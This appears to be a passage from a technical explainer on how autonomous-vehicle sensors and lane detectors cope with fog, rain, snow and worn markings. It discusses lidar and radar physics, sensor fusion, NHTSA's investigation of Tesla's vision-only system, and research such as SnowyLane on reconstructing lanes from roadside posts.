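Even in clear air, the echo from a target large enough to catch the whole beam weakens with the square of the distance. Such a target at 50 m in this fog returns about as much light as it would at 224 m on a clear day. A lidar that can just detect the target at 200 m in clear air can detect it only up to about 48 m away in the fog. To stop within that distance on wet asphalt (μ = 0.6) with a half-second delay, the car would have to stay below about 76 km/h, according to the stopping formula in the previous section.

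Fog also sends some light straight back to the sensor. *Robo3D* (2023) compares the weakened echo from the real target with the strongest echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the model replaces the target's point with a false one at the fog's distance. A single pulse can therefore remove a point from a real object and add one to a nearby object that does not exist.

*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing* found that dense simulated fog shrank the lidar's view to a small circle around the car. The detection software also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car. Real fog can be harder to predict than the formula suggests, because α varies from place to place. *Fog-FWL* (2026) therefore simulates drifting patches of fog in front of objects, with density that varies from point to point.

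### Spray, snow and wet asphalt

Spray behind a lorry can be more confusing than fog because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the traffic. A cluster of laser points in the cloud may resemble a solid object, and braking hard for it on a motorway could cause a crash. Snowflakes usually produce scattered points close to the sensor, but they also settle on its cover and can block the beam completely.

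A wet road removes lidar points instead of adding them. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters laser light in all directions, including back to the car. A film of water is smoother and reflects most of the beam forwards, away from the sensor. This effect is worse at shallow angles, and a beam from a lidar 2 m above the ground meets the road 30 m ahead at only about 4 degrees. The missing points can look like a hole in the road. If the reflected beam hits another car and returns by the same route, it can also create a mirror image of that car below the road.

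### What radar can and cannot resolve

Radar is much less sensitive to these conditions. *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) describes its performance as constant across various kinds of bad weather. Radar also measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, using the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when its source or reflector moves. Small movements, such as swinging legs or turning wheels, add their own frequency patterns, which can help software distinguish people from vehicles.

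Radar's drawback is poor angular resolution. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For 4-millimetre waves and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.04 radians, or about 2 metres at 50 metres away. The radar may therefore not detect a pedestrian standing next to a parked car as a separate object. Many systems also reduce the raw radar signal to a few strong points before they look for objects, and Leitgeb and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists lose the most detail in this step.

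Road conditions can impair radar too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research on sediment that weakens radar signals, on misaligned sensors and on interference between radars. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) cites studies of how rain reflects radar waves. Fog has little effect on radar, but a radar covered by wet snow or mud may perform far worse.

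Some studies assume that radar is robust to bad weather instead of measuring it. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds simulated weather to camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because earlier studies had found that fog and rain had negligible effects on radar. This simplification is reasonable for testing fusion software, but a good result isn't further evidence that radar works in bad weather.

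### Cleaning the lens and the data

Wipers, heaters and jets can remove water, ice or dirt from a sensor's cover, but they cannot remove fog from the air between the car and a pedestrian.

Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, tested a device that cleans a camera lens by blowing a curtain of air across it. Its parts cost less than 100 euros. Using a research car in Linz, they recorded a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions and counted the frames in which a neural network detected the person.

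| Condition | Frames with the pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| No rain, clean lens | 100% |
| Rain, no air jet | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air jet | 41.6% |

With the jet, the network detected the pedestrian five times as often, but it still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames. The test covered one camera in one scene, and the rain may have changed between recordings. The network, YOLOv4-tiny, is a small model from 2020, so a current system trained on rainy images would probably do better than it did without the jet. Still, the result illustrates how much a wet lens can affect a detector that works perfectly in dry conditions.

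Other ways of cleaning a lens have drawbacks too. Sabry and colleagues report that water-repellent coatings help only partly and sprays must be reapplied often. Ultrasonic cleaners, which shake drops off the glass, cost more than 100 euros per camera and need their own electronics, while heated housings from the film industry can cost several thousand. The air jet is cheap, but its blower needs mains-voltage power from an inverter, and a production car would need a tougher and more compact version for all its cameras.

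Software can also clean the data. A simple lidar filter deletes weak points that have few neighbours, which removes many snowflakes. But a distant pedestrian may also produce only a few weak points, and a stricter filter increases the risk of deleting those too.

Full-waveform lidar discards less information. An ordinary lidar reduces each returning signal to one or a few points, whereas a full-waveform sensor records the strength of the light over time. The recording can therefore include both an early bump from fog and a later, smaller bump from a car. *Fog-FWL* uses such data to train software to recover the hidden car. This can work only if the later echo is strong enough to distinguish from noise, and it gives the self-driving vehicle much more data to process.

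*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a generative model to restore degraded data before detection. Restoration may make a partial signal easier to use, but where no signal remains, the model can only fill the gap with what was common in its training data, which on most roads is empty road.

### Combining sensors and learning from bad weather

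Sensor fusion can compensate for a poor reading if the software gives more weight to the sensors that still work. Leitgeb and colleagues built a system that starts from radar and adds detail from a camera. It divides the area ahead into a grid and stores 128 numbers, called features, for each cell. One map, $M_\text{radar}$, contains features from radar only, and a second, $M_\text{camera}$, contains the radar features after the system has refined them with camera data. A learned gate, Γ, mixes the two:

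$$M = \Gamma\, M_\text{radar} + (1 - \Gamma)\, M_\text{camera}$$

If snow covers the lens, the gate should be close to 1 so that the system ignores the camera. In clear weather it can be lower, and the camera's detail helps to identify pedestrians and cyclists. But the gate is a small neural network, so it may not recognise an image spoiled by, say, road salt if the training data contain no such images.

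Training on bad weather can prepare both the detector and the gate for it, but mixing different conditions can cause problems. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that when a single network learned from a mixture of weather conditions, adjustments that helped in one condition conflicted with those that helped in another, which made its performance unstable. The paper proposes a mixture of experts, a network with specialised parts for different conditions. More data therefore helps only if the model's structure suits it, and the system must also pick the right specialised part for the conditions.

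Real recordings of driving in bad weather are scarce compared with ordinary driving data. The DENSE dataset has about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, including some in real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 m. It has another 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. ACDC contains street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, each with a matching photograph of the same place in good conditions. K-Radar has about 35,000 frames of synchronised camera, lidar and radar data recorded in seven weather conditions.

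Even these labels, such as "heavy snow", describe the weather but not whether the camera could still make out the road. *RAF* (2026) therefore sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by the state of the camera image. The view is clear in 21 sequences and partly blocked in 28. In the other 9, weather obscures the whole image and no objects are visible, so better image recognition wouldn't help. A fusion system then has to rely on lidar and radar, which the weather may also have affected.

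Scores on K-Radar need similar care. Researchers usually report average precision, which rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false detections. They often report it only for ordinary cars within 72 m ahead and 6.4 m to each side, so a system can score well and still miss a child on the pavement. Leitgeb and colleagues are among the first to report separate results for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. Their headline figure, a 12.1% improvement over recent radar-camera systems, is for cars and does not measure how much any system's performance drops in bad weather.

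K-Radar also cannot completely isolate the effect of weather, because its snowy and clear sequences come from different drives. A lower score in snow may partly reflect busier traffic or more distant cars. ACDC's matching photographs reduce this problem for cameras. The air-jet test, though small, has a similar advantage because the task stays the same while the lens condition changes.

### The argument for cameras alone

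Tesla removed the forward radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 and has relied on cameras since. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that because people drive by sight, a car should be able to drive with cameras and a good enough neural network. Cameras are cheap, and with only one type of sensor, the software doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different types. For example, a radar echo from an overhead sign might make a car brake even though the camera correctly shows a clear road.

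When somebody posted that Tesla's Full Self-Driving struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also claimed that the system can drive "in whiteout conditions". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, lists both among 15 public statements that the company must explain.

In a third statement on the list, Tesla wrote that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which means that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This is an unusually direct version of the view that enough data can prepare a system for rare situations. The rate comes to about 200 million miles a day and presumably includes ordinary driving by people. A fleet this large will certainly record a lot of fog, and the system can learn from those images to slow down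 in it. But more images can't teach the system to find a stopped car that scattered light has removed from the image.

The comparison with people supports the camera-only approach less than it first appears to. People drive by sight, but they also crash in fog, and they can lower a sun visor, move their head or wipe the glass. Their eyes also adapt to a wide range of brightness. The comparison does show that driving by sight is possible when the driver slows down enough for the conditions, and the same would apply to a camera-only car.

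Tesla's safety figures are better evidence that its system works in everyday driving. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with the system engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures don't separate clear weather from fog, and drivers may switch the system off when visibility drops. They also measure the system together with its supervising driver, so they can't show how well the cameras alone would cope.

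### The argument for several sensors

Supporters of combining different types of sensor argue that cameras, lidar and radar fail under different conditions. Leitgeb and colleagues write that "a combination of modalities will benefit robust perception". Three of the four work at research institutes or a university and two, with some overlap, have posts at Infineon, which sells radar chips and would gain if more cars used them. But their physical argument doesn't depend on that interest. Fog that reduces a laser echo to 5% leaves most of a radar signal intact, and low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar.

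Waymo uses this approach. Its cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a Turkish news report in Yeniçağ. The report also says Musk acknowledged that Tesla's cameras have trouble at night with small, dark animals on grey asphalt. An active sensor such as lidar emits its own light, so it doesn't need street lamps to detect them.

Even in good weather, an extra sensor can make distance estimates much more accurate. *Diffusion-Based Restoration* lists results on KITTI, a dataset of daytime drives, averaged over three levels of difficulty. Average precision for cars was 9.0 for a detector using a single camera image, 83.1 for one using lidar, and 87.1 for one using both. KITTI counts a detection only if the predicted three-dimensional box closely matches the real one, so the camera-only detector may have found many cars but placed them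 at the wrong distance. Tesla uses several cameras, video and far more training data, and would presumably score much higher than 9.0.

Conflicting readings are a problem, but they also show that a sensor may be wrong. If a radar detects a large object 60 m ahead and the camera image shows nothing, one of them is probably wrong, and the car can slow down while it finds out which. A camera-only system would have no such warning and would carry on. Advocates of camera-only systems can reply that a poor radar raises so many false alarms that the software learns to ignore it. That objection was stronger when car radars had very coarse resolution.

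Musk may accept part of this. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American site Electrek, says that he conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar existed at the time. It also says that Tesla engineers had warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. These accounts are second-hand, but the reported concession is plausible. If it is accurate, the remaining disagreement is about whether the available radars are good enough to justify their cost and complexity, which engineers can test. Leitgeb and colleagues count low cost among the advantages of combining radar with cameras and describe lidar as the expensive option.

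### Noticing a degraded view

No combination of sensors works well enough in all conditions. A driving system therefore needs degradation detection, software that tests whether the sensor data is still good enough for driving. It might look for a patch of the image that stays blurred, a drop in overall contrast or a sudden loss of distant laser points. With several sensors, it can also check whether their readings still match.

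It is hard for the software to notice when the sensors cannot see, because a missed object triggers no error message. A grey image with no car in it could mean that the road is empty or that fog has hidden a car. Besides detecting obstacles, the software has to estimate how far away it could detect one, for example from the most distant lane line or roadside post still visible, and limit the car's speed to match. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly treated bad weather as a problem of detection and paid little attention to decisions based on incomplete or conflicting data.

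False alarms make the threshold hard to set. Suppose the view is seriously degraded during one minute in a thousand, and the software catches 99% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it would give 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the software would miss more of the minutes when the view is seriously degraded.

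The timing also matters when a person has to take over. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and start braking travels 61 m in that time, then another 60 m while stopping on a dry road with μ = 0.8. The total, about 121 m, is more than the 100 m of visibility in the fog example. The driver therefore needs the warning on entering the fog, because a warning that appears when the car ahead becomes visible is too late even if the software reacts instantly.

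### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating late and missing warnings from Tesla's driver assistance (reference EA26002). It opened this engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 for an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis followed a smaller inquiry that began in October 2024 with four crashes and ended with nine. One person died and another was injured. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

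In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not recognise that the cameras' view had deteriorated or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This suggests that the system both missed the vehicle and failed to recognise that it might miss one.

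NHTSA is concerned about glare, fog and airborne dust, which it calls relatively common. In its letter, the agency defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear", and gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. The case is therefore mainly about light and particles between the camera and the road, so a cleaner lens would not have been enough. Radar can usually detect a vehicle through fog or dust, but NHTSA has not published an analysis of whether radar would have prevented these crashes.

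Tesla introduced its degradation detection in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. NHTSA said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

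Tesla has also described a technique called direct photon counting, which it said in April 2025 eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw brightness readings from the camera chip, before they are processed into a picture. This could well preserve detail in very bright or dark areas, but it couldn't restore light that fog or dust had scattered away from the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for the software and hardware versions that use the technique.

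In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so made the system miss more real hazards.

We can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because NHTSA has not published how many miles the system covered in glare, fog or dust. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents. The agency has not yet concluded that the vehicles have a defect.

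The investigation concerns a system that the driver must supervise, and NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that the system had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. An unreliable warning matters most when the driver isn't watching. NHTSA has also raised concerns with Tesla about messages that recommend the system when a driver may be unable to supervise it continuously.

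Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. In worse conditions, the software has to slow down or stop by itself, because a driverless car has nobody to take over. The findings about supervised Teslas don't establish how well the Cybercab does this, as it may run different software.

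As part of the investigation, NHTSA has also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about that document. Digital Trends still described the investigation as active after a crash on 13 October. The public may not get to read all of Tesla's answers. In the earlier inquiry, Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

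## Staying in lane when markings are wet, worn, covered or different

Even with clean sensors in clear air, a car can lose track of its lane if the paint is hard to see. A typical lane is about 3.5 m wide and a car about 2 m, which leaves about 75 cm on each side, so the software has to know the car's sideways position to within a few tens of centimetres.

### From an image to a position in the lane

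The oldest lane detectors look for edges. A Canny filter marks pixels where the brightness changes sharply, and a Hough transform finds straight lines that pass through many of those pixels. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) describes these methods as effective for simple lanes but sensitive to shadows, worn paint and changes in light. Neural networks instead learn from labelled images what a lane line looks like. One network, LaneNet, labels the pixels that belong to lines, then groups them into separate lines. Another, SCNN, passes information across the image row by row and column by column, so visible dashes help it fill in a hidden stretch between them.

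The software then has to convert the points it has found in the image into positions on the road. Suppose the camera is at height $h$ above a flat road and has a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point $y$ pixels below the horizon and $x$ pixels to one side lies at

$$Z = \frac{fh}{y}, \qquad X = \frac{xh}{y}$$

where $Z$ is the distance ahead and $X$ the distance to the side. With $f$ = 1,000 and $h$ = 1.4 m, a point 35 pixels below the horizon is 40 m away. A line 12 cm wide is only 3 pixels wide at that distance.

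Next, the software fits a curve to the points on each line, for example

$$X = a + bZ + cZ^2$$

Here $a$ is the sideways distance from the car to the line, $b$ describes the angle between them, and $c$ describes how sharply the road bends. If $a$ is −1.6 m for the left line and 1.9 m for the right one, the lane is 3.5 m wide and its centre is 15 cm to the right of the car, so the car should steer slightly right.

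The conversion is sensitive to small errors. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking, every point in the image moves up by about 9 pixels. Software that still uses the old horizon would place a point 40 m away at about 53 m and make the lane a third too wide there. *Lane Detection System for Driver Assistance in Vehicles* (2024) found that a similar conversion distorted the lane on sharp bends. Its simple detector was 92% accurate by day and 85% at night or in poor visibility, and it did worse on heavily worn lines.

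### Why a wet line vanishes at night

By day, a white line stands out because it reflects more light than the asphalt. At night most of the light comes from the headlights, and plain paint would scatter it in all directions, so road crews embed small glass beads in the paint. According to Roads & Bridges' *Wet Retroreflective Pavement Markings Can Help Prevent Crashes*, a bead bends the incoming light towards its back, the pigment behind it reflects the light, and the bead bends it again on the way out, so that it returns in a cone towards the vehicle.

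How strongly the bead bends light depends on $n$, the refractive index of the glass divided by that of whatever surrounds it. Standard glass beads have an index of 1.5, air 1.0 and water 1.33, so $n$ falls from 1.5 in air to 1.13 under water. A ball of diameter $D$ focuses parallel light at a distance from its centre of

$$F = \frac{nD}{4(n-1)}$$

In air, a glass bead of diameter $D$ focuses light 0.75$D$ from its centre, just behind the bead, so the light lands on a small spot of pigment. Under water, the focal distance is 2.2$D$. The light then spreads over a much larger area of pigment and returns in a wider cone, so less of it reaches the camera. The Virginia Transportation Research Council gives scattering by the water film as a second cause of the loss.

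Retroreflectivity measures how strongly a marking returns headlight light towards the vehicle. Its unit is the millicandela per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx), the brightness of the line for each lux of light that falls on it. A line with a value of 50 that receives 2 lux from the headlights has a brightness of 100 millicandelas per square metre. The US national standard, the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) *Markings* (2023), sets values for dry roads only. The table compares these values with two recommendations that also cover wet conditions.

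| Source of the value | Dry, mcd/m²/lx | Wet, mcd/m²/lx |
|---|---|---|
| US requirement, speed limits of 35 mph and above | 50 | None |
| US recommendation, speed limits of 70 mph and above | 100 | None |
| European Union Road Federation recommendation | 150 | 35 |
| Virginia Transportation Research Council recommendation | 150 | 150 |

According to Roads & Bridges' *Safety in Retroreflectivity*, the US values give an older driver about 2.2 seconds of preview, or 69 m at 70 mph, without allowing for bad weather or glare. A good dry value is also a poor predictor of performance in the rain, because a marking's wet and dry values correlate only weakly and deteriorate differently over time, as *Human Factors Assessment of Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity* reports. In the Virginia study, the council judged 150 adequate for 55 mph on a dry road but only 40 mph on a wet one.

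### A test on real wet lines

Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured what this does to a lane detector. They drove a car with an open-source driver assistance system along real markings at an Austrian proving ground, first on a dry road and then under a rain simulator. Some of the lines were flat. Others had a raised structure that helps water drain away. From the system's own video, the researchers calculated the contrast between line and road:

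$$C = \frac{L_\text{line} - L_\text{road}}{L_\text{line} + L_\text{road}}$$

Here $L$ is brightness. A contrast of 0.59 means the line is almost four times as bright as the road, and 0.06 means it is only 13% brighter.

| Conditions | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
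| Dusk, dry, glare | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, rain, glare | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, wet road, glare | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Structured lines helped a lot on a wet road at night, and somewhat in daytime rain. Flat lines did better in rain at dusk with glare, so Certad and colleagues overstate their results when they write that structured lines were consistently more reliable in poor visibility. Two of the four authors work for a company that makes marking materials. The test covered only one driving system, at 8 or 30 km/h.

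The second dash under the rain simulator, more than 18 m away, was not visible in the video in any of the three wet conditions. A car at 110 km/h covers 18 m in 0.6 seconds, which is enough time to correct a small drift but not to prepare for a bend.

The system still detected flat lines more than half the time when they had almost no contrast. It probably also used other features of the road, which Certad and colleagues say is why they could not find a minimum contrast below which detection fails.

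### Worn paint, old lines and tar seams

Worn paint is a problem partly because a detector may still produce a neat curve from a few remaining specks. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment* notes that lane detectors locate a line without measuring how visible or continuous it is. A planner that receives only the curve gets no signal to slow down. It could check for indirect signs of trouble, such as a line that jumps between frames or a lane that suddenly measures 5 m across.

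When a road authority moves a lane, it has to remove the old lines. Grinding off the paint often leaves a pale scar, and black cover paint can shine when it is wet. FHWA requires authorities to make obsolete lines unrecognisable "as soon as practicable", and *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs* (Babic, Babic and colleagues, 2023) lists better removal among possible improvements for European countries. An old line that crosses the current lane at a slight angle is especially dangerous. If a car at 90 km/h follows one that diverges by 2 degrees, it drifts sideways at almost 0.9 m/s and uses up its 75 cm margin in less than a second.

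Tar seams cause a similar error. Crews seal cracks with bitumen, which leaves dark stripes that often run along the lane. An edge filter responds to any sharp change in brightness, whether the stripe is lighter or darker than the road. In low sun or rain, the smooth bitumen can look brighter than the asphalt, as paint does. A neural network can learn to reject seams by their irregular path and uneven width. Lidar can also help, because bitumen has no glass beads and returns much less laser light than good paint.

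*LanEvil* (2024) tested five neural lane detectors on misleading features such as shadows and road damage. On average, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false lines, fell by 10.7. Shadows reduced performance the most, and road damage had a much smaller effect. GANet, the detector with the best results on undisturbed images, lost the most accuracy.

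### Lines in another country

The meaning of lane line colors varies by country. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic or marks the left edge of a divided road, while white lines separate lanes going in the same direction. In Germany and Austria, permanent lines are normally white, and yellow lines mark temporary lanes at road works. A detector trained only on American roads might locate an Austrian yellow line correctly but still treat it as the boundary with oncoming traffic.

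The model needs the car's country as an input, as well as more foreign images, because the same yellow line has different meanings in Europe and North America. Satellite positioning is easily accurate enough to identify the country, and engineers can store each country's rules in the software.

Line dimensions also differ. FHWA recommends 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps (about 3 m and 9 m) and sets a normal width of 4 to 6 inches. The Austrian motorway lines in the proving-ground test were 12 cm wide, with 6 m dashes spaced 12 m apart. In rain that hides everything beyond 18 m, a camera might therefore detect only one of these dashes. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), suggests that agencies wanting to support automated vehicles use lines at least 6 inches wide.

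Some roads also have raised reflective markers, either beside the paint or instead of it. *Wet Night Visibility of Pavement Markings* compared six technologies and found that these markers and wet-reflective tape performed best, while ordinary paint with glass beads performed worst. But a row of separate markers looks different from a continuous line, so a detector needs training examples of it. Snowploughs can also knock raised markers off the road.

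International approval tests do little to check how vehicles handle wet, worn, covered or different lane markings. UNECE's *Regulation No 130* (2014), a United Nations rule on lane departure warnings for buses and lorries, includes the line patterns of many countries, from Canada to Japan. However, the manufacturer only has to test the vehicle on one country's lines, in good condition and on a dry surface, and can submit documents instead of testing the others. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 99/01* (2024) adds Australian markings to the list. Both rules apply to systems that warn a human driver, who can still steer correctly if the system misreads a line, so passing these tests would be weak evidence that a driverless car can cope abroad.

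### What to follow when the paint has gone

A high-definition map lets the car follow a lane line it cannot detect. The car matches its lidar scan to the map to estimate its position and heading, then looks up where the lane should be. Both estimates must be accurate, since a half-degree error in heading shifts the expected lane by 35 cm 40 m ahead of the car. Matching is harder on an open road between fields, which has few fixed objects, and in snow, which can bury kerbs or create banks that resemble them.

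A car can know its exact position and still drive in the wrong place. Suppose a snowplough leaves a bank that covers the outer metre of a 3.5 m lane. A 2 m wide car that keeps to the centre of the mapped lane would drive 25 cm into the bank. It has to treat the bank as the new edge of the road and check whether the remaining 2.5 m is enough.

Road edges and barriers are useful because the car can detect them directly. Lidar can easily detect a guard rail, but the rail's distance from the lane may change along the road, and the rail usually ends at junctions. Snow hides the edge between asphalt and grass, and a gravel road may have no clear edge.

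Other vehicles also show where the lane is. The software can record the paths of several cars ahead and steer along their average, or follow the tyre tracks they leave in snow. A single car's path is unreliable because the car may be turning off or sliding. On an empty road there are no cars to follow, and old tracks may lead into a driveway.

However, traffic can be a better guide than the map. When snow hides the lines on a three-lane road, drivers often form two wider lanes, and a car that keeps to its mapped lane may end up between them. It is usually safer to move with the traffic, as long as that does not take the car towards oncoming vehicles. A system would not learn to do this from recordings of dry roads, because drivers there follow the painted lines.

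When several of these sources are available, the software can average them, usually weighting each by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its typical error. If the map has a typical error of 10 cm and a faint line has one of 30 cm, the map gets nine times the weight. Averaging works when the positions differ only slightly. If the lane positions from the map and the traffic are 2 m apart, the average lies between two lanes, and the software has to choose one lane.

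### SnowyLane and roadside posts

Roadside posts can remain visible after snow has covered the lane markings and road edges. In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) used these posts to reconstruct lanes on German rural roads. They also tested whether including winter images in the training data improves ordinary lane detectors.

The researchers generated all their images in the driving simulator CARLA, using a new map they built with German road layouts, hills, trees and snow pushed aside by ploughs. They produced 80,000 frames, 20,000 in summer conditions and 20,000 at each of three snow levels, half of them with posts. In light snow the lines are still visible. At the medium level, vehicles have left tracks, and snow covers some of the lines at the road's edge. Deep snow hides both the lines and the asphalt. Each frame comes with lidar data and the exact position of every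 line, even where snow hides it. Recording those positions on a real road would take a lot of work.

They trained three lane detectors, first on summer frames only and then on winter frames. The detectors were SCNN; RESA, which like SCNN passes information across the image; and UFLD, which picks the most likely position of each line in a series of image rows. The 2D accuracy is the share of points within 5 pixels of the true line. The 3D accuracy measures positions on the road, with a tolerance of 10 cm. The table combines results for all snow levels and includes two versions of the post method.

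| Method | 2D, summer training | 2D, winter training | 3D, summer training | 3D, winter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (camera) | 4% | 87% | 3% | 13% |
| RESA (camera) | 6% | 87% | 9% | 13% |
| UFLD (camera) | 62% | 73% | 14% | 27% |
| Posts found by camera (Faster R-CNN) | – | – | 0% | 57% |
| Posts found by lidar (PV-RCNN) | – | – | 56% | 56% |

Gamerdinger and colleagues report a gain of about 80 percentage points in 2D accuracy for SCNN and RESA, but the true gain is probably smaller. The summer-trained SCNN's reported average is 4% across three snow levels with equal numbers of frames. However, it scored 56% in light snow and 4% in deep snow, so its average should be at least 20% even if it found nothing in medium snow. With an average of 20%, the gain would be 67 points, still a large improvement.

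In light snow, winter training raised SCNN's 2D accuracy from 56% to 92% but lowered its 3D accuracy from 47% to 6%. The 3D measure's stricter tolerance cannot fully explain the drop, because the same network scored above 90% on both measures on summer roads. Gamerdinger and colleagues do not explain it, but they report that a separate safety score stayed close to its maximum because the sideways errors were small enough at 50 km/h. Even so, a car steers by positions on the road, so the 2D gain alone does not show that it would keep its lane better.

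UFLD scored 62% without any winter training because, according to the researchers, it had learned that these rural roads always have two lanes of a fixed width. That is a reasonable assumption on this map, but it could be wrong on a real road with a third lane.

The post method relies on a fixed layout too, but states it openly. German posts stand 50 cm outside the edge line, and lanes on this type of road are 3.5 m wide. After an object detector has found the posts, the software joins each pair of consecutive ones with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by four points:

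$$B(t) = (1-t)^3P_0 + 3(1-t)^2tP_1 + 3(1-t)t^2P_2 + t^3P_3$$

$P_0$ and $P_3$ are the posts, and $t$ runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. The control points $P_1$ and $P_2$ set the curve's direction as it leaves the first post and reaches the second. Each lies in line with the road at the nearer post, about a third of the distance between the posts away from it.

For example, suppose the next post is 30 m ahead and 3 m to the left, on a steady bend. With the first post at (0, 0) and the second at (30, 3), the control points are (10, 0) and (20, 1). Halfway along, the formula gives a point 15 m ahead and 0.75 m to the left. A straight line between the posts would put it 1.5 m to the left, an error of 75 cm.

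The software then shifts the curve 50 cm towards the road to get the edge line, and another 3.5 m to get the centre line. It calculates the number of lanes from the distance $d$ between posts on opposite sides:

$$\text{lanes} = \frac{d - 1}{3.5}$$

Posts 8 m apart mean two lanes, and posts 11.5 m apart mean three.

In deep snow, the best versions of this method reached a 3D accuracy of 74%, compared with 29% for the best lane detector. Two of the three camera-based detectors found no posts when trained in summer, because they had learned to find white posts against green fields. The lidar detector PV-RCNN scored 74% in deep snow without winter training, since a post has the same shape in every season. When the researchers added falling snow, the same two camera detectors dropped to 9% and 12% in deep snow, even after winter training, while both lidar detectors stayed above 70%.

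The main weakness is short range. The posts are about 30 m apart, and the detector often finds only one more ahead. Gamerdinger and colleagues could extend the curve by 10 m before errors became large, so the car may be able to locate its lane for only about 40 m ahead. To stop within that distance on snow (μ = 0.2) with a half-second delay, it would have to stay below about 42 km/h.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested no real images, so their percentages can't be applied to real roads. They trained and tested the detectors on scenes from the same simulated map, where every post is in its standard position. On a real road, a plough may knock posts over, drifts may bury them, and wet snow may stick to them. The post method also works only where posts follow a known standard. The study supports the idea that winter training data help a camera-based detector, but it doesn't show how much simulated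 snow would help with real snow.

### Better paint or vehicles that need none

Improving the paint is cheap. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022), the rule that introduced the US minimum values, puts the extra cost at about $16 million in the first year and $29 million in each later year, including nearly $26 million for new markings. The rule would pay for itself if it saved three lives a year, a tiny share of the roughly 10,000 people killed annually in crashes on dark, unlit US roads.

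The benefit of the minimum retroreflectivity values is less certain than their cost. FHWA could not quantify it because nobody knows how reflective the lines were when and where people crashed. Studies of retroreflectivity and crashes have had mixed results. FHWA based the values on the needs of human drivers with an average age of 62 and expects automated systems to benefit as well.

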